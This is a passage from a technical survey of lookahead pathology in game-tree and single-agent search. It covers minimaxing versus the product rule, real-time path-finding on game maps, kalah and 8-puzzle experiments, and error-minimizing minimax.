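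Kaindl and Scheucher (1998), in *Benefits of using multivalued functions for minimaxing*, reached the opposite conclusion. As Luštrek describes it, their model has 84 possible scores but only two true values. Scores change gradually from each position to the next, starting at the root. At the leaves, positions with high scores are more likely to be wins and those with low scores more likely to be losses, so an extreme score is less likely to be wrong than one in the middle. Extreme scores are more common deeper in the tree, so the evaluation function becomes more accurate with depth.

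This model was not pathological, and Kaindl and Scheucher considered the many scores essential. They also found that the similarity between neighbouring positions was usually enough to prevent pathology, even without the improvement in accuracy. They did not report results for the improvement alone because they thought Pearl had already shown it was not enough. Luštrek suspected this was a mistake, since the real-valued model avoids pathology with independent positions.

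The results conflict less than they appear to. Allowing more possible scores does not help if the function is just as likely to confuse a win with a loss at every depth. In Nau's early theorem, for example, the functions could return many scores, but the probability of each score depended only on who was winning. More scores help when they record how one-sided a position is, so that the function makes fewer mistakes about clear wins and losses, and when such positions are more common deeper in the tree. Luštrek likewise concluded that having more possible scores matters mainly because it allows a more realistic model of errors and of similarity between positions.

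In *Independent-valued minimax*, Gams, Luštrek and Bratko (2012) revisited the question of whether minimaxing is pathological or beneficial when position values are independent.

### Errors that all the moves share

Sadikov and colleagues' study of king and rook against king is a useful test of these ideas because the true values are known and have many grades. Excluding symmetrical duplicates, there are 25,233 positions from which White can checkmate within 16 moves. The researchers added normal noise, with standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves, to the exact number of moves to mate. They then searched up to 32 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

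Two of the supposed protections against pathology were present. Neighbouring positions had related values, and White could easily end the winning attempt by losing the rook or allowing stalemate. The program always recognized these two blunders. Even so, searching hardly improved the accuracy of the values.

Most of the damage came from *bias*, a shared shift in the values. It arose because White made the last choice in every search and picked the lowest noisy estimate. The bias appeared mainly in the first two levels of search and was larger when the initial noise was larger.

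The researchers separated the bias from the rest of the error. If B is the average amount by which the values are too low, and σ′ is the error that remains after adding B to each of them, the total error σ satisfies

$$\sigma^2=B^2+\sigma'^2 .$$

Suppose a search reduces the remaining error from 1 move to 0.5 but makes every estimate 1 move too low. The total error rises from 1 to about 1.12, although the program can now compare its moves more accurately.

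The researchers tested the quality of play by having White play out every position against a perfect opponent and counting how many more moves it needed than a perfect player would. With noise of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly even without searching. With somewhat larger noise, it needed a deeper search to play well. With noise of 5 or 20 moves, it could not force checkmate within the 50-move limit. At these noise levels, correcting for bias was not enough, because the remaining error fell at first but rose again in deeper searches.

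The endgame is a favourable case for deep search. It has only 28,056 distinct positions, including those already mated or drawn, and each keeps the same noisy score wherever it appears. Different lines of play therefore often lead to the same position and the same error. This kind of overlap removed pathology in Nau's G-games, but the experiment did not separate its effect from those of the other factors that can prevent pathology.

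A shift in values is harmless only if it affects all available moves about equally. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko (2005), in *Bias and pathology in minimax search*, continued this work, which linked the shift to one player having many more moves than the other. If some moves lead to parts of the tree where this imbalance is greater, their values may shift further, and the program may choose the wrong move. Sadikov and colleagues also proposed studying searches that follow some lines to an even depth and others to an odd one. White would then make the last move in some lines and Black in others, which could shift the values of competing moves in opposite directions.

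## In which real games and puzzles has it been measured?

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek, Parker, Bratko and Gams, 2010) is the main attempt to connect the theory with measurements. They measured how often a program chose correctly at different search depths, first on artificial trees and then in two chess endgames, the African board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. Zuckerman and colleagues later summarized the results.

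### Comparing one depth with the next

The 2010 study defined the *degree of pathology* at search depth d as

$$\frac{\text{share of correct choices at depth } d}{\text{share of correct choices at depth } d+1}.$$

If the ratio is above 1, searching one move deeper makes the choices worse. In Nau's P-games with five moves per position and seven moves left, for example, accuracy fell from 59.4% at depth 1 to 56.6% at depth 2, a ratio of 1.05. In the matching N-games, accuracy rose from 96.9% to 99.2%, a ratio of 0.98.

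On the artificial trees, pathology was generally more common and more severe when positions had more moves, the evaluation function had fewer possible values and neighbouring positions were less alike. Earlier studies had linked each factor to pathology, and the 2010 study varied all three in the same model.

In the two chess endgames, deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological. These findings are compatible because deeper search can correct more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose a program finds a correct move in 85% of positions at one depth and 90% at the next, and its mistakes at the two depths are unrelated. The deeper search then replaces a correct move with a wrong one in 8.5% of positions and a wrong move with a correct one in 13.5%. A moderate share of pathological positions is therefore normal for any search that sometimes makes mistakes,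 and it doesn't mean the program should search less deeply.

### Kalah with changed rules

The most striking result came from kalah, a game in which each player has a row of pits containing seeds and a store for captured seeds. A player picks up all the seeds in one pit and drops them one at a time into the pits that follow, and the player who collects more seeds wins. The 2010 study found pathology throughout the game when the branching factor was high enough. Zuckerman and colleagues describe kalah as the first real game in which anyone had found this.

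The researchers did not use the ordinary rules, however. They made three changes:

- Kalah normally ends when one player runs out of seeds in the pits on their side. The altered game ended after a fixed number of moves.
- A player normally has to choose a pit that contains seeds. The altered game also allowed a player to choose an empty pit, which left the board unchanged, so that every position had the same number of moves.
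- A player whose last seed lands in the store normally moves again. In the altered game, the turn always passed to the opponent.

The first two changes removed early endings and varying numbers of moves, two of the features that might protect real games from pathology. They also removed information that the shape of the tree would otherwise provide, because in ordinary kalah a player with few seeds often has few moves.

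Letting players choose empty pits could also have made pathology less likely, because it makes some neighbouring positions identical. If a player has three empty pits, choosing any of them leads to the same position. Without a comparison between the ordinary and altered rules, it is hard to tell how much each change mattered. The experiment shows that pathology can arise in a game whose outcomes depend on moving seeds around a board rather than on squares filled at random, but it does not show that a program for ordinary kalah should look fewer moves ahead.

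### Search without an opponent

The 2010 study also classified 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle as pathological. In this puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a frame with nine spaces until they are in order. There is no opponent, so a search for the shortest route to the goal takes the minimum at every level instead of alternating between the maximum and the minimum.

If a puzzle or map is too large to search completely, a *real-time* agent looks a few moves ahead, makes one or more moves, and searches again. For each position at the edge of its search, it adds the cost of getting there to a *heuristic* estimate of the remaining cost, then heads for the position with the lowest total. The heuristic does the same job as an evaluation function in a game.

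In the following example, every move costs 1. The agent can first move to A or B. A leads to A1 and A2, and B leads to B1 and B2.

| Position | Cost to reach it | Estimated remaining cost | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| A1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A is the correct choice because the shortest route through A has length 6 and the shortest route through B has length 8. An agent that looks one move ahead finds totals of 4 for A and 5 for B, so it chooses A. An agent that looks two moves ahead finds lowest totals of 6 through A and 5 through B, so it chooses B.

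The heuristic in this example is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. It is also *consistent*, because the estimates for two neighbouring positions never differ by more than the cost of moving between them. With such a heuristic, searching deeper never lowers a move's estimated total cost or raises it above the true cost, so the estimate cannot become less accurate. The deeper search in the example still makes the wrong choice because it fully corrects the estimate for A but leaves the estimate for B uncorrected.

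Bulitko, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, were the first to demonstrate pathology without an opponent. They used a small artificial tree and found the effect even with admissible and consistent heuristics. Bulitko observed it in the 8-puzzle the same year.

In *Pathology in Single Agent Search*, Luštrek found that consistency was the most effective property for preventing pathology in artificial trees. This is compatible with the result of Bulitko and colleagues, because a property can make pathology less common without ruling it out. The findings on admissible heuristics conflict more directly. Luštrek found that they reduced pathology in artificial trees, but Sadikov and Bratko found that *pessimistic* heuristics, which never underestimate the cost, were better at preventing it in the 8-puzzle.

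The factors that affect pathology in two-player games also matter in one-player trees. In *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search* (2012), Tavčar generated 10,000 trees for each combination of settings, with two to ten moves per position and up to 300 possible values. The agent in this model seeks the highest value instead of the lowest cost, but the reasoning is the same.

With no opponent to block it, the highest possible value reaches the top of the tree if just one leaf has it. In a tree ten levels deep with two moves per position, this happens half the time even if only about one leaf in 1,500 has that value. Tavčar therefore kept the highest value rare enough that it reached the top in at most half of the trees.

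Deeper search increased the error for most branching factors and numbers of values when neighbouring leaves were independent, but the pathology mostly disappeared when they were as similar as possible. Similarity had a stronger effect than the branching factor or the number of values.

Tavčar measured pathology by dividing the error rate of the deeper search by that of the shallower one. When a program makes few mistakes, this ratio is much more sensitive than the one in the 2010 study. If searching deeper lowers accuracy from 98% to 96%, the error rate doubles, so Tavčar's measure is 2, while the 2010 measure is 1.02.

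Tavčar also compared the model with earlier results for the 8-puzzle. The two behaved similarly when the heuristic had at least 20 possible values, but with fewer values the model was more pathological than the puzzle. A common heuristic for the puzzle, the *Manhattan distance*, adds up the horizontal and vertical steps from each tile to its place. Tavčar suggested that the difference arose because this heuristic is exact when the solution is fewer than eight moves away, which would protect the puzzle from pathology much as early endings protect two-player games.

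The similarity of neighbouring positions is hard to vary in a real puzzle. In *Search Pathology of 8 Puzzle*, Piltaver and colleagues (2007) used variations of the puzzle, including some with diagonal moves. According to Tavčar, they found less pathology when neighbouring positions were more alike. Tavčar found the same in randomly generated mazes by comparing an agent's first move when it searched one step ahead with its first move when it searched five.

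### Finding a path on game maps

Video games are a practical test because they often have to guide many characters at once, with little time for each. Luštrek and Bulitko (2006), in *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, note that path-finding can take 60% to 70% of the processor time a game sets aside for AI. They tested an agent on five grid maps from commercial games, where it can move from a square to any of the eight neighbouring squares that is unblocked. Its heuristic is the distance to the goal on a map without obstacles, which is both admissible and consistent.

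The agent used Learning Real-Time Search (LRTS). It searches d moves ahead, walks to the most promising square at the edge of the search, and only then searches again. If a search shows that the estimate for the square where it began was too low, the agent raises that estimate. Without this learning, the agent could walk back and forth in a dead end forever.

The researchers generated 1,000 problems with the goal up to 100 units away and solved each one with search depths from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over all the problems for some of these depths.

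| Search depth | Path length | Squares examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 226.4 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

The best fixed depth was 1. Looking two moves ahead made the average path 29% longer. At depth 10, the path was still 7% longer than at depth 1, although the agent examined about 19 times as many squares per move.

No single depth was best for every problem. If the agent had used the best of the ten depths on each problem, the average path would have been 107.9, or 38.5% shorter than at depth 1. An agent cannot know the best depth in advance, so this is only the potential gain. On one map with a fixed goal, Luštrek and Bulitko divided the squares into 58 groups and calculated a good depth for each group beforehand. The agent then used the depth stored for its current group, which shortened its average path by 33%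 compared with the best fixed depth.

Luštrek and Bulitko found pathology in a larger share of problems in a second study, *Thinking Too Much*. They again used 1,000 problems, but this time the goal was always between 90 and 100 units away. They called a problem pathological if the path became longer at any of the nine increases in search depth, and 92.8% of problems met this definition. When they instead measured the share of moves that did not lie on a shortest path, 93.7% of problems were pathological. Both figures were slightly over 60% in the 2006 study.

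These percentages make the problem look worse than it is. If search depth had no effect and path lengths varied at random, almost every problem would show at least one increase, and the average would be about 4.5 increases out of nine. The average in the second study was about 2.4, so the path got longer at roughly a quarter of the steps, and the count does not measure by how much. The average path lengths in the 2006 study are stronger evidence because they show that most of the harm came from going from depth 1 to depth 2.

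### Why the shallower agent did so well

Luštrek and Bulitko first checked whether the maps caused the pathology. They placed the agent on individual squares, without any learning, and looked at its first move. Only 3.9% of squares had any depth at which searching one move deeper turned a correct move into a wrong one. They then changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the share of wrong moves rose with depth at least once.

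| Experiment | Pathological problems |
|---|---|
| Complete algorithm | 93.7% |
| Pessimistic heuristic | 86.1% |
| Moves judged without the learned corrections | 70.4% |
| New search before every move | 34.7% |
| First moves only, on squares the agent had visited, without learning | 23.2% |
| First moves only, on random squares, without learning | 16.9% |

How often the agent searched made the biggest difference. On open ground, a search to depth 10 covers 441 squares, compared with nine at depth 1. But an agent searching to depth 10 then takes ten moves before it searches again, while an agent searching to depth 1 searches before every move. At depths above 1, the agent's paths were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter when it searched before every move than when it made several moves between searches, but it examined up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem.

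Learning also favoured shallow searches. An agent that looks one move ahead often returns to squares it has already visited, where it can use its earlier corrections. Luštrek and Bulitko found that the corrections the agent encountered became smaller as search depth increased.

They tried to treat all depths equally by correcting the estimate for every square inside the search area, not just the one at its centre. This made paths much shorter but left the share of pathological problems almost unchanged, at 93.3%. The agent reached the goal sooner and returned to corrected squares less often, so the benefit of learning fell even more steeply with depth. This kind of learning also keeps the heuristic consistent, so on these maps consistency did not prevent pathology.

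Luštrek and Bulitko used a pessimistic heuristic to test a different explanation. An agent that picks the lowest of many optimistic estimates tends to pick one that is much too low, and a deeper search gives it more estimates to choose from. If the estimates are all too high, the lowest is likely to be among the most accurate. They created the pessimistic heuristic by adding the original heuristic's error to the true distance instead of subtracting it. The resulting paths were nearly optimal, 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than with the original heuristic.

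This experiment supports the explanation less clearly than the shorter paths suggest. The share of pathological problems fell only slightly, and in 55% of problems the path became longer at four or more of the nine steps, compared with 18% for the original heuristic. This may be partly because even a tiny difference counts as an increase when paths are nearly optimal at every depth. The heuristic is also unrealistic, because an agent that knew the true distances would not need to search.

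Most of the pathology on these maps therefore has a different cause from the one in Beal's and Nau's models. The shallow agent searches more often and learns more along the way, so the agents differ in more than search depth. The experiments on individual squares are closer to the original question, and they found much less pathology.

The 2006 study supports this distinction. To exclude tiny differences, Luštrek and Bulitko ignored any increase in the share of wrong moves that was 9% or less of the share at the previous depth. They chose this limit so that fewer than 5% of problems would be pathological in the experiment on individual squares. But with the complete algorithm, 57.7% of problems remained pathological, so small random differences cannot explain the result.

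### More players and hidden information

In games with more than two players, a program can use an extension of minimaxing called *maxⁿ*. It gives each position a list of scores, one for each player, and assumes that each player will choose the move whose list gives them the highest score. If the first of three players can choose between the lists (3, 4, 2) and (5, 1, 6), the program backs up the second list, because 5 is higher than 3.

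Zuckerman and colleagues report that Mutchler proved, several years after Nau's and Beal's discoveries, that maxⁿ can also be pathological. This is a mathematical result about game trees, not a measurement of a real game. It is not surprising, because positions in which every move is bad also occur in multiplayer games.

Games with hidden information need a different definition of decision accuracy, because they often have no single correct move. In poker, for example, a player does not know the opponent's cards, and the best strategy may involve choosing at random between several moves.

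Kroer and Sandholm studied games of this kind in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2015). In their model, one player reasons about the whole game, while the other looks only a limited number of moves ahead. They designed algorithms to find the best strategy for the first player to commit to in advance. They did not look for an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's, because that would require the second player to reason about the whole game too. How well a limited search performs in this model depends partly on how the opponent exploits its limits, whereas a winning chess move wins against any opponent.

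### Extra search in modern chess engines

In chess, more search still makes strong programs stronger, but each increase helps less than the one before. *Time odds matches*, on the site rebel13.nl, tested this by having engines play copies of themselves with different amounts of thinking time. The table shows how many Elo points each engine gained when its time doubled.

| Increase in thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
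|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | +37 | +55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | +35 | +47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | +15 | +44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | +27 | +34 |

Every doubling made both engines stronger. Komodo's gain fell steadily from 55 points, enough to score about 58% against the slower copy, to 34 points, or about 55%. Stockfish's gains were less regular, but the rise from 15 to 27 points means little because each copy played between 1,000 and 2,750 games, and chance can easily shift a rating by five or ten points over 1,000 or 2,000 games. An earlier test on rebel13.nl also found diminishing returns for Stockfish 9.

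These gains are far smaller than the 250 points Belle gained from each extra move of depth, but they come from doubling the search time. Doubling the time does not add a fixed number of moves to the search, because modern engines follow promising lines much further than other lines.

Diminishing returns are also distinct from mild pathology, because scores can level off even when deeper search still improves the moves. Two copies of a very strong engine draw many of their games, which leaves the faster copy little room to improve its score. Draws also became more common with search depth in Heinz's experiment with Fritz.

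Both engines tested are several versions old, and newer ones may gain more or less from extra time. Match results also average over whole games, so they cannot show in which positions an engine would have chosen a better move with less time. The 2010 study found such positions in chess endgames, even though deeper search helped overall.

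## Is multiplying probabilities better than minimaxing?

In 1981 Judea Pearl proposed a cure for pathology that changes only how the program combines the evaluation function's scores. The program treats the scores as probabilities and multiplies them instead of taking maximums and minimums.

### A function of the estimates

Minimaxing gives the correct result when the scores at the leaves are exact. In *Heuristic Search Theory*, Pearl objected that programs need to estimate a position's minimax value but instead minimax the leaf estimates as though they were exact. *Product Propagation* (Kaindl, Horacek and Scheucher, 2017) reports that Pearl compared this to one of the deadly sins of statistics.

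Suppose each score is the probability that Max has a forced win, and Min has two replies that both score 0.60. Minimaxing gives the position the lower of the two scores, which is 0.60. But Max has a forced win from this position only if he has one after both replies. If the two values are independent, the probability of this is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

In general, let X₁ be 1 if Max can force a win after the first reply and 0 otherwise, and let X₂ be the same for the second. If the probabilities of a forced win are p₁ and p₂, then

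$$E[\min(X_1,X_2)]=p_1p_2\ \le\ \min(p_1,p_2).$$

Where Min is to move, minimaxing uses the minimum of p₁ and p₂ instead of their product, so it overrates the position. Where Max is to move, one winning move is enough, and the probability of having at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Minimaxing uses the maximum of p₁ and p₂, which is never higher than this probability, so it underrates the position.

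The *product rule* uses the correct probabilities for independent positions. If e(s) estimates the probability that Max can force a win from position s, the backed-up value is

$$P(s,d)=\begin{cases} e(s) & \text{if } d=0,\\[2pt] 1-\prod_{s'}\big(1-P(s',d-1)\big) & \text{if Max is to move at } s,\\[2pt] \prod_{s'}P(s',d-1) & \text{if Min is to move at } s.\end{cases}$$

Others multiplied probabilities before Pearl did. Kaindl and colleagues trace the method to a 1968 program by James Slagle and Philip Bursky, who already noted that the probabilities are generally not independent in practice.

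In the following example, Max chooses between two moves, and Min has two replies to each.

| Max's move | Score after Min's first reply | Score after Min's second reply | Minimaxing | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A minimaxing program plays A, and one that uses the product rule plays B. Move A gives Min two fair chances of finding a refutation, while B gives Min one slightly better chance and another that almost certainly fails.

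### What the scores have to mean

The product rule needs scores that are real probabilities, whereas minimaxing uses only the order of the scores. If the evaluation function returned 0.62 instead of 0.95 in the example, the order of the four scores would stay the same and minimaxing would still choose A. Under the product rule, the value of B would fall to 0.34, and the program would switch from B to A. A chess score measured in pawns therefore has to be converted into a probability before the product rule can use it, and a poor conversion can change which move the program chooses.

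The rule is also correct only if the positions are independent. At the opposite extreme, suppose that whenever the less promising of two positions is a win for Max, the more promising one is too. Then the probability that both are wins is the lower score, and the probability that at least one is a win is the higher score. Minimaxing gives these values, so A is the better move.

Real games fall between these two cases. If the two replies are linked in this way in a share f of cases and independent in the rest, A is worth 0.36 + 0.24f and B about 0.52 + 0.03f. B remains the better move until f reaches about 76%, so the product rule picks the better move here even with a good deal of similarity between siblings. But a deeper search repeats the error of assuming independence at every level.

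Pearl also defended minimaxing. An opponent who relies on the same scores does not know which reply really works, and will answer B with the reply that leaves Max a 0.55 chance. Max's chances are then 0.60 after A and 0.55 after B, which are the values minimaxing gives. Pearl suggested that this might be why practical programs play better when they search deeper.

Kaindl and colleagues objected that the product rule gives a move extra credit for replies that a strong opponent would avoid, such as the one worth 0.95. In their example, this leads the program into a position it loses unless the opponent blunders. Which argument applies depends on how well the scores identify the opponent's good replies.

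### Better choices but few extra wins

Nau tested the product rule in 1983 on P-games, where sibling positions are independent, and N-games, where they tend to be alike. Nau used the share of winning squares as the probability of a forced win. The table shows decision accuracy with two moves per position and 13 moves left.

| Search depth | P-game, minimaxing | P-game, product rule | N-game, minimaxing | N-game, product rule |
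|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 62.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 61.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 62.2% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 7 | 58.1% | 62.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 63.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 67.7% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The product rule removed the pathology in P-games, but it did not make deeper search very useful. Accuracy barely changed up to depth 5, and most of the gain came close to the end of the game. In N-games, the two rules differed by less than 1.3% at every depth and game length, a gap small enough to be due to chance, so treating similar siblings as independent did little harm in these games.

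Nau then had programs using the two rules play each other, both searching to the same depth. He generated 1,600 P-games of ten moves, and the programs played each board twice, taking turns moving first. The product rule did best at depth 6, where it won 54.0% of the 3,200 games, and worst at depth 3, where it won 47.8%. With a second evaluation function, which used the share of winning squares to better approximate the probability of a forced win, the product rule's best result rose to 54.9%.

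Nau called the results somewhat disappointing, but they are consistent with the accuracy figures. In a ten-move game, a program that searches six moves ahead plays perfectly once seven moves are left. The programs can therefore differ only in the first three moves, and each makes just one or two of them. The table shows their accuracy at those points.

| Moves left | Minimaxing, depth 6 | Product rule, depth 6 |
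|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| 9 | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

A better choice matters only if the player has a forced win at that moment, and a later mistake can still lose that win. Nau followed every possible sequence of right and wrong moves and calculated that the product rule should win 53.9% of the games, which almost exactly matched its actual win rate.

Many boards also favour one side so strongly that it wins both times, whichever program plays it, so each program wins one game and the total moves towards 50%. In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, a 1985 paper that went online much later, Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) counted only the boards on which one program won both games. At depth 6 there were 567 of these, about a third of all the boards, and the product rule won 348, or 61.4%. The other 1,033 boards gave each program one win, so the product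 rule won 1,729 of the 3,200 games overall, the same 54.0% as before.

### Averaging the two rules

According to Nau and colleagues, which rule is better depends on what happens after the move. Minimaxing is best if the program will never revise its scores for the positions it has already examined, while the product rule is best if the scores are independent probabilities and neither player makes a mistake after the first move. A real program falls between these cases because it searches again after every move and gets better but still imperfect estimates.

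They therefore tried an intermediate rule, which they called average propagation. In the earlier example, averaging the two backed-up values gives 0.48 for A and 0.54 for B. The table shows the percentage of decisive boards that each rule won in ten-move P-games, with the share of winning squares as the evaluation function.

| Search depth | Product rule against minimaxing | Averaging against minimaxing | Averaging against product rule |
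|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 63.7% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| 6 | 61.4% | 73.3% | 71.8% |
| 7 | 55.4% | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 77.4% | 73.7% |

Averaging won every contest, and only its win over minimaxing at depth 3 could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the product rule mostly disappeared when the programs used an evaluation function that calculated the exact probability of a forced win from certain features of the board. So averaging helped partly by compensating for scores that were not true probabilities.

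The results for other games were less clear. In N-games, averaging scored slightly above 50% against minimaxing, but never significantly so, and minimaxing beat the product rule at depths 3 and 4. In G-games, where players remove numbers from the ends of a row, Nau and colleagues could play out all 2,048 possible boards. Minimaxing did somewhat worse than the alternatives when all the methods used a simple evaluation function, and somewhat better when they used one designed for the game. In Othello, a student named Teague found minimaxing markedly better than both alternatives.

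### Predicting which rule will win

The G-game results suggest that a good evaluation function favours minimaxing. Chi and Nau (2013), in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, written in 1986, tried to turn this into a prediction. Suppose Max can move to position m or position n, and m has the higher score or an equal one. They defined the *rate of heuristic flaw* as

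$$r=\Pr[\,n\text{ is a win}\mid m\text{ is a loss and } e(m)\ge e(n)\,].$$

It measures how often the lower-scoring move wins when the higher-scoring one loses. For pairs ordered in this way, the probability that Max has a winning move is

$$\Pr[m\text{ is a win}]+\Pr[m\text{ is a loss}]\cdot r .$$

If r is zero, the second term disappears and the position is worth as much as its best move, which is its minimax value. If the two moves are independent, r is the probability that n is a win, and the formula becomes the product rule. With probabilities of 0.6 for m and 0.5 for n, the position is worth 0.6 if r is zero and 0.8 if the moves are independent. Chi and Nau therefore expected minimaxing to do better when r is low and the product rule to do better when r is high.

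Chi and Nau tested this on kalah, giving each player only three pits with at most six seeds in each to make the game small enough to solve. The evaluation function was the difference between the numbers of seeds the players had captured. They also tested a version that did not end when a player ran out of moves and another without extra turns. The table shows how often the product rule won, counting only the starting boards on which one program won both games.

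| Search depth | No early endings, r = 0.230 | Ordinary rules, r = 0.263 | No extra turns, r = 0.295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 45.4% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| 6 | 36.6% | 58.4% | 66.3% |
| 7 | 29.7% | 57.9% | 60.4% |

The overall pattern matches the prediction, and this was the first time the product rule had beaten minimaxing in a game that people actually play. But chance alone would put three versions of one game in the predicted order one time in six, and the three estimates of r are barely distinguishable statistically. Chi and Nau also stopped a contest once it had at least 100 decisive boards and a significant difference, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

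Chi and Nau were surprised that removing early endings helped minimaxing, since Pearl and Abramson had found that early endings and recognized wins protect minimaxing from pathology. The two findings are compatible because Pearl and Abramson compared deeper with shallower minimaxing, while the kalah contests compared two rules at the same depth.

*Comparison of the Minimax and Product Back-Up Rules*, a follow-up by Chi and Nau, kept the rules of kalah fixed and varied the evaluation function. They redefined the rate as the probability that, of two random positions at the same depth, the higher-scored one is a loss and the other is a win. As this rate rose from 0.077 to 0.135, the product rule's share of wins in two-move searches rose from 51.2% to 63.4%. In Othello, minimaxing beat the product rule 82.8% of the time with a strong evaluation function and 63.1% with a simple count of pieces.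 The stronger function presumably had the lower rate, but nobody measured it.

At an error rate of zero, minimaxing always finds a winning move if there is one, but the product rule may not. Suppose, in the example with moves A and B, every position scoring above 0.58 is a win for Max and every position below it is a loss. Then A is a forced win and B is not, but the product rule chooses B.

Chi and Nau played P-games with an evaluation function that mixed the true result with random noise. Minimaxing did better than multiplying probabilities at low error rates and worse at high ones, but in between its results rose and fell within a range of about 47% to 53%. They acknowledged that a single number might not capture this behaviour, especially one that uses minimaxing to define a correct move. The error rate is also hard to measure, since finding out which positions are wins requires solving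 the game, although one can often guess which of two evaluation functions has the lower rate.

### The price of evaluating every position

All these contests gave both programs the same search depth, but not necessarily equal time. A program that minimaxes can use alpha-beta pruning to skip positions that cannot affect its choice. In the example, once it has calculated that A is worth 0.60 and that Min can answer B with a reply worth 0.55, it can reject B without evaluating the other reply.

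Under the product rule, A is worth 0.36, and the reply worth 0.55 shows only that B is worth 0.55 or less. The program has to evaluate the other reply to find out that B is better. It could skip that reply only if the first one had scored 0.36 or less. Chi and Nau noted in their follow-up that nobody had developed a pruning method for the product rule, and that no correct method could prune as much as the methods for minimaxing.

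The difference in cost is large. With 30 moves per position, a product-rule search to depth 4 evaluates 810,000 positions. Alpha-beta must evaluate at least

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

positions at depth d, and it achieves this if it always examines the best moves first. At depth 7 this comes to 836,999 positions, so for almost the same effort a program that minimaxes can look three moves further ahead. In practice the order is not perfect. Kaindl and colleagues put the gain at about a third more depth if the moves are in random order, and close to double the depth with the good ordering that chess programs achieve.

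Experiments compared the product rule with minimaxing in artificial trees built with Kaindl and Scheucher's 1998 model, which was designed to resemble chess. When both methods used estimated probabilities and searched to the same depth, the product rule did slightly better at depth 2, winning 5,212 decisive pairs of games to minimaxing's 4,834. Minimaxing won at depth 3 and at all depths from 5 upwards. When the product rule received the true probabilities, which real programs do not have, it won at every depth. But a minimax search to depth 8 still made fewer wrong choices than a product-rule search to depth 4 with the true probabilities.

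Kaindl and colleagues concluded that the product rule is worth considering when a game has so many moves that only very shallow searches are possible. Nau and colleagues had suggested using it for backgammon because the dice make deep searches impractical and alpha-beta saves little work in shallow ones. Neither suggestion applies to chess, where minimaxing gains more from searching deeper than it loses by treating estimates as exact. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), minimaxing dominated game-playing research from 1950 to 2006. The method that then became popular averages the results of sampled games instead of multiplying probabilities.

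### Multiplying probabilities to solve games

The product rule has been more successful in programs that try to prove who wins. Such a program builds its tree one position at a time and uses the probabilities only to decide where to search next. It finishes when it has worked backwards from real results to the starting position, so a wrong probability slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong.

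In *Developments on Product Propagation*, Saffidine and Cazenave compared basic versions of several solving methods. On a 6-by-6 board of domineering, a game in which players take turns placing dominoes, their best version of the product rule took 5.3 seconds and alpha-beta took 40.7. On a 7-by-6 board, the product rule took 55 seconds and alpha-beta took more than an hour and a half. But alpha-beta was faster in nogo, a variant of Go in which the first player to capture loses. It solved the 4-by-4 board in 33 seconds, while the same version of the product rule took more than six minutes.

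Saffidine and Cazenave acknowledged that the independence assumption is usually wrong, but used it because it is simple and works well. In *Probability based Proof Number Search*, Song, Iida and van den Herik also combined probabilities this way to solve games, but estimated the probability at each leaf by simulating games from it.

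## Can a search keep track of its own errors?

Minimaxing and the product rule both pass a single number up the tree for each position. Other methods also pass up a measure of how reliable that number is, so the program can detect when searching has made its evaluation of a position worse. Related methods soften the maximum and minimum, so a position's value depends on several moves instead of only the best one.

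### Keeping the more reliable value

In *error-minimizing minimax* (EMM), which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2009, each position has a value, won or lost, and an estimated probability that this value is wrong. At the leaves, both come from the evaluation function. At every position above them, the program takes four steps:

1. It evaluates the position directly and notes the error of that evaluation.
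2. It backs up the values of the available moves by minimaxing.
3. It calculates the error of the backed-up value from the errors of the moves.
4. It keeps whichever value has the smaller error.

The third step extends the earlier error formulas for positions of types A to D. Each move i now has its own error, ε_i, and "wins" and "losses" are the moves that appear to win or lose:

$$\varepsilon=\begin{cases}1-\prod_i(1-\varepsilon_i) & \text{if every move appears to lose},\\[4pt] \prod_{\text{wins}}\varepsilon_i\ \prod_{\text{losses}}(1-\varepsilon_i) & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

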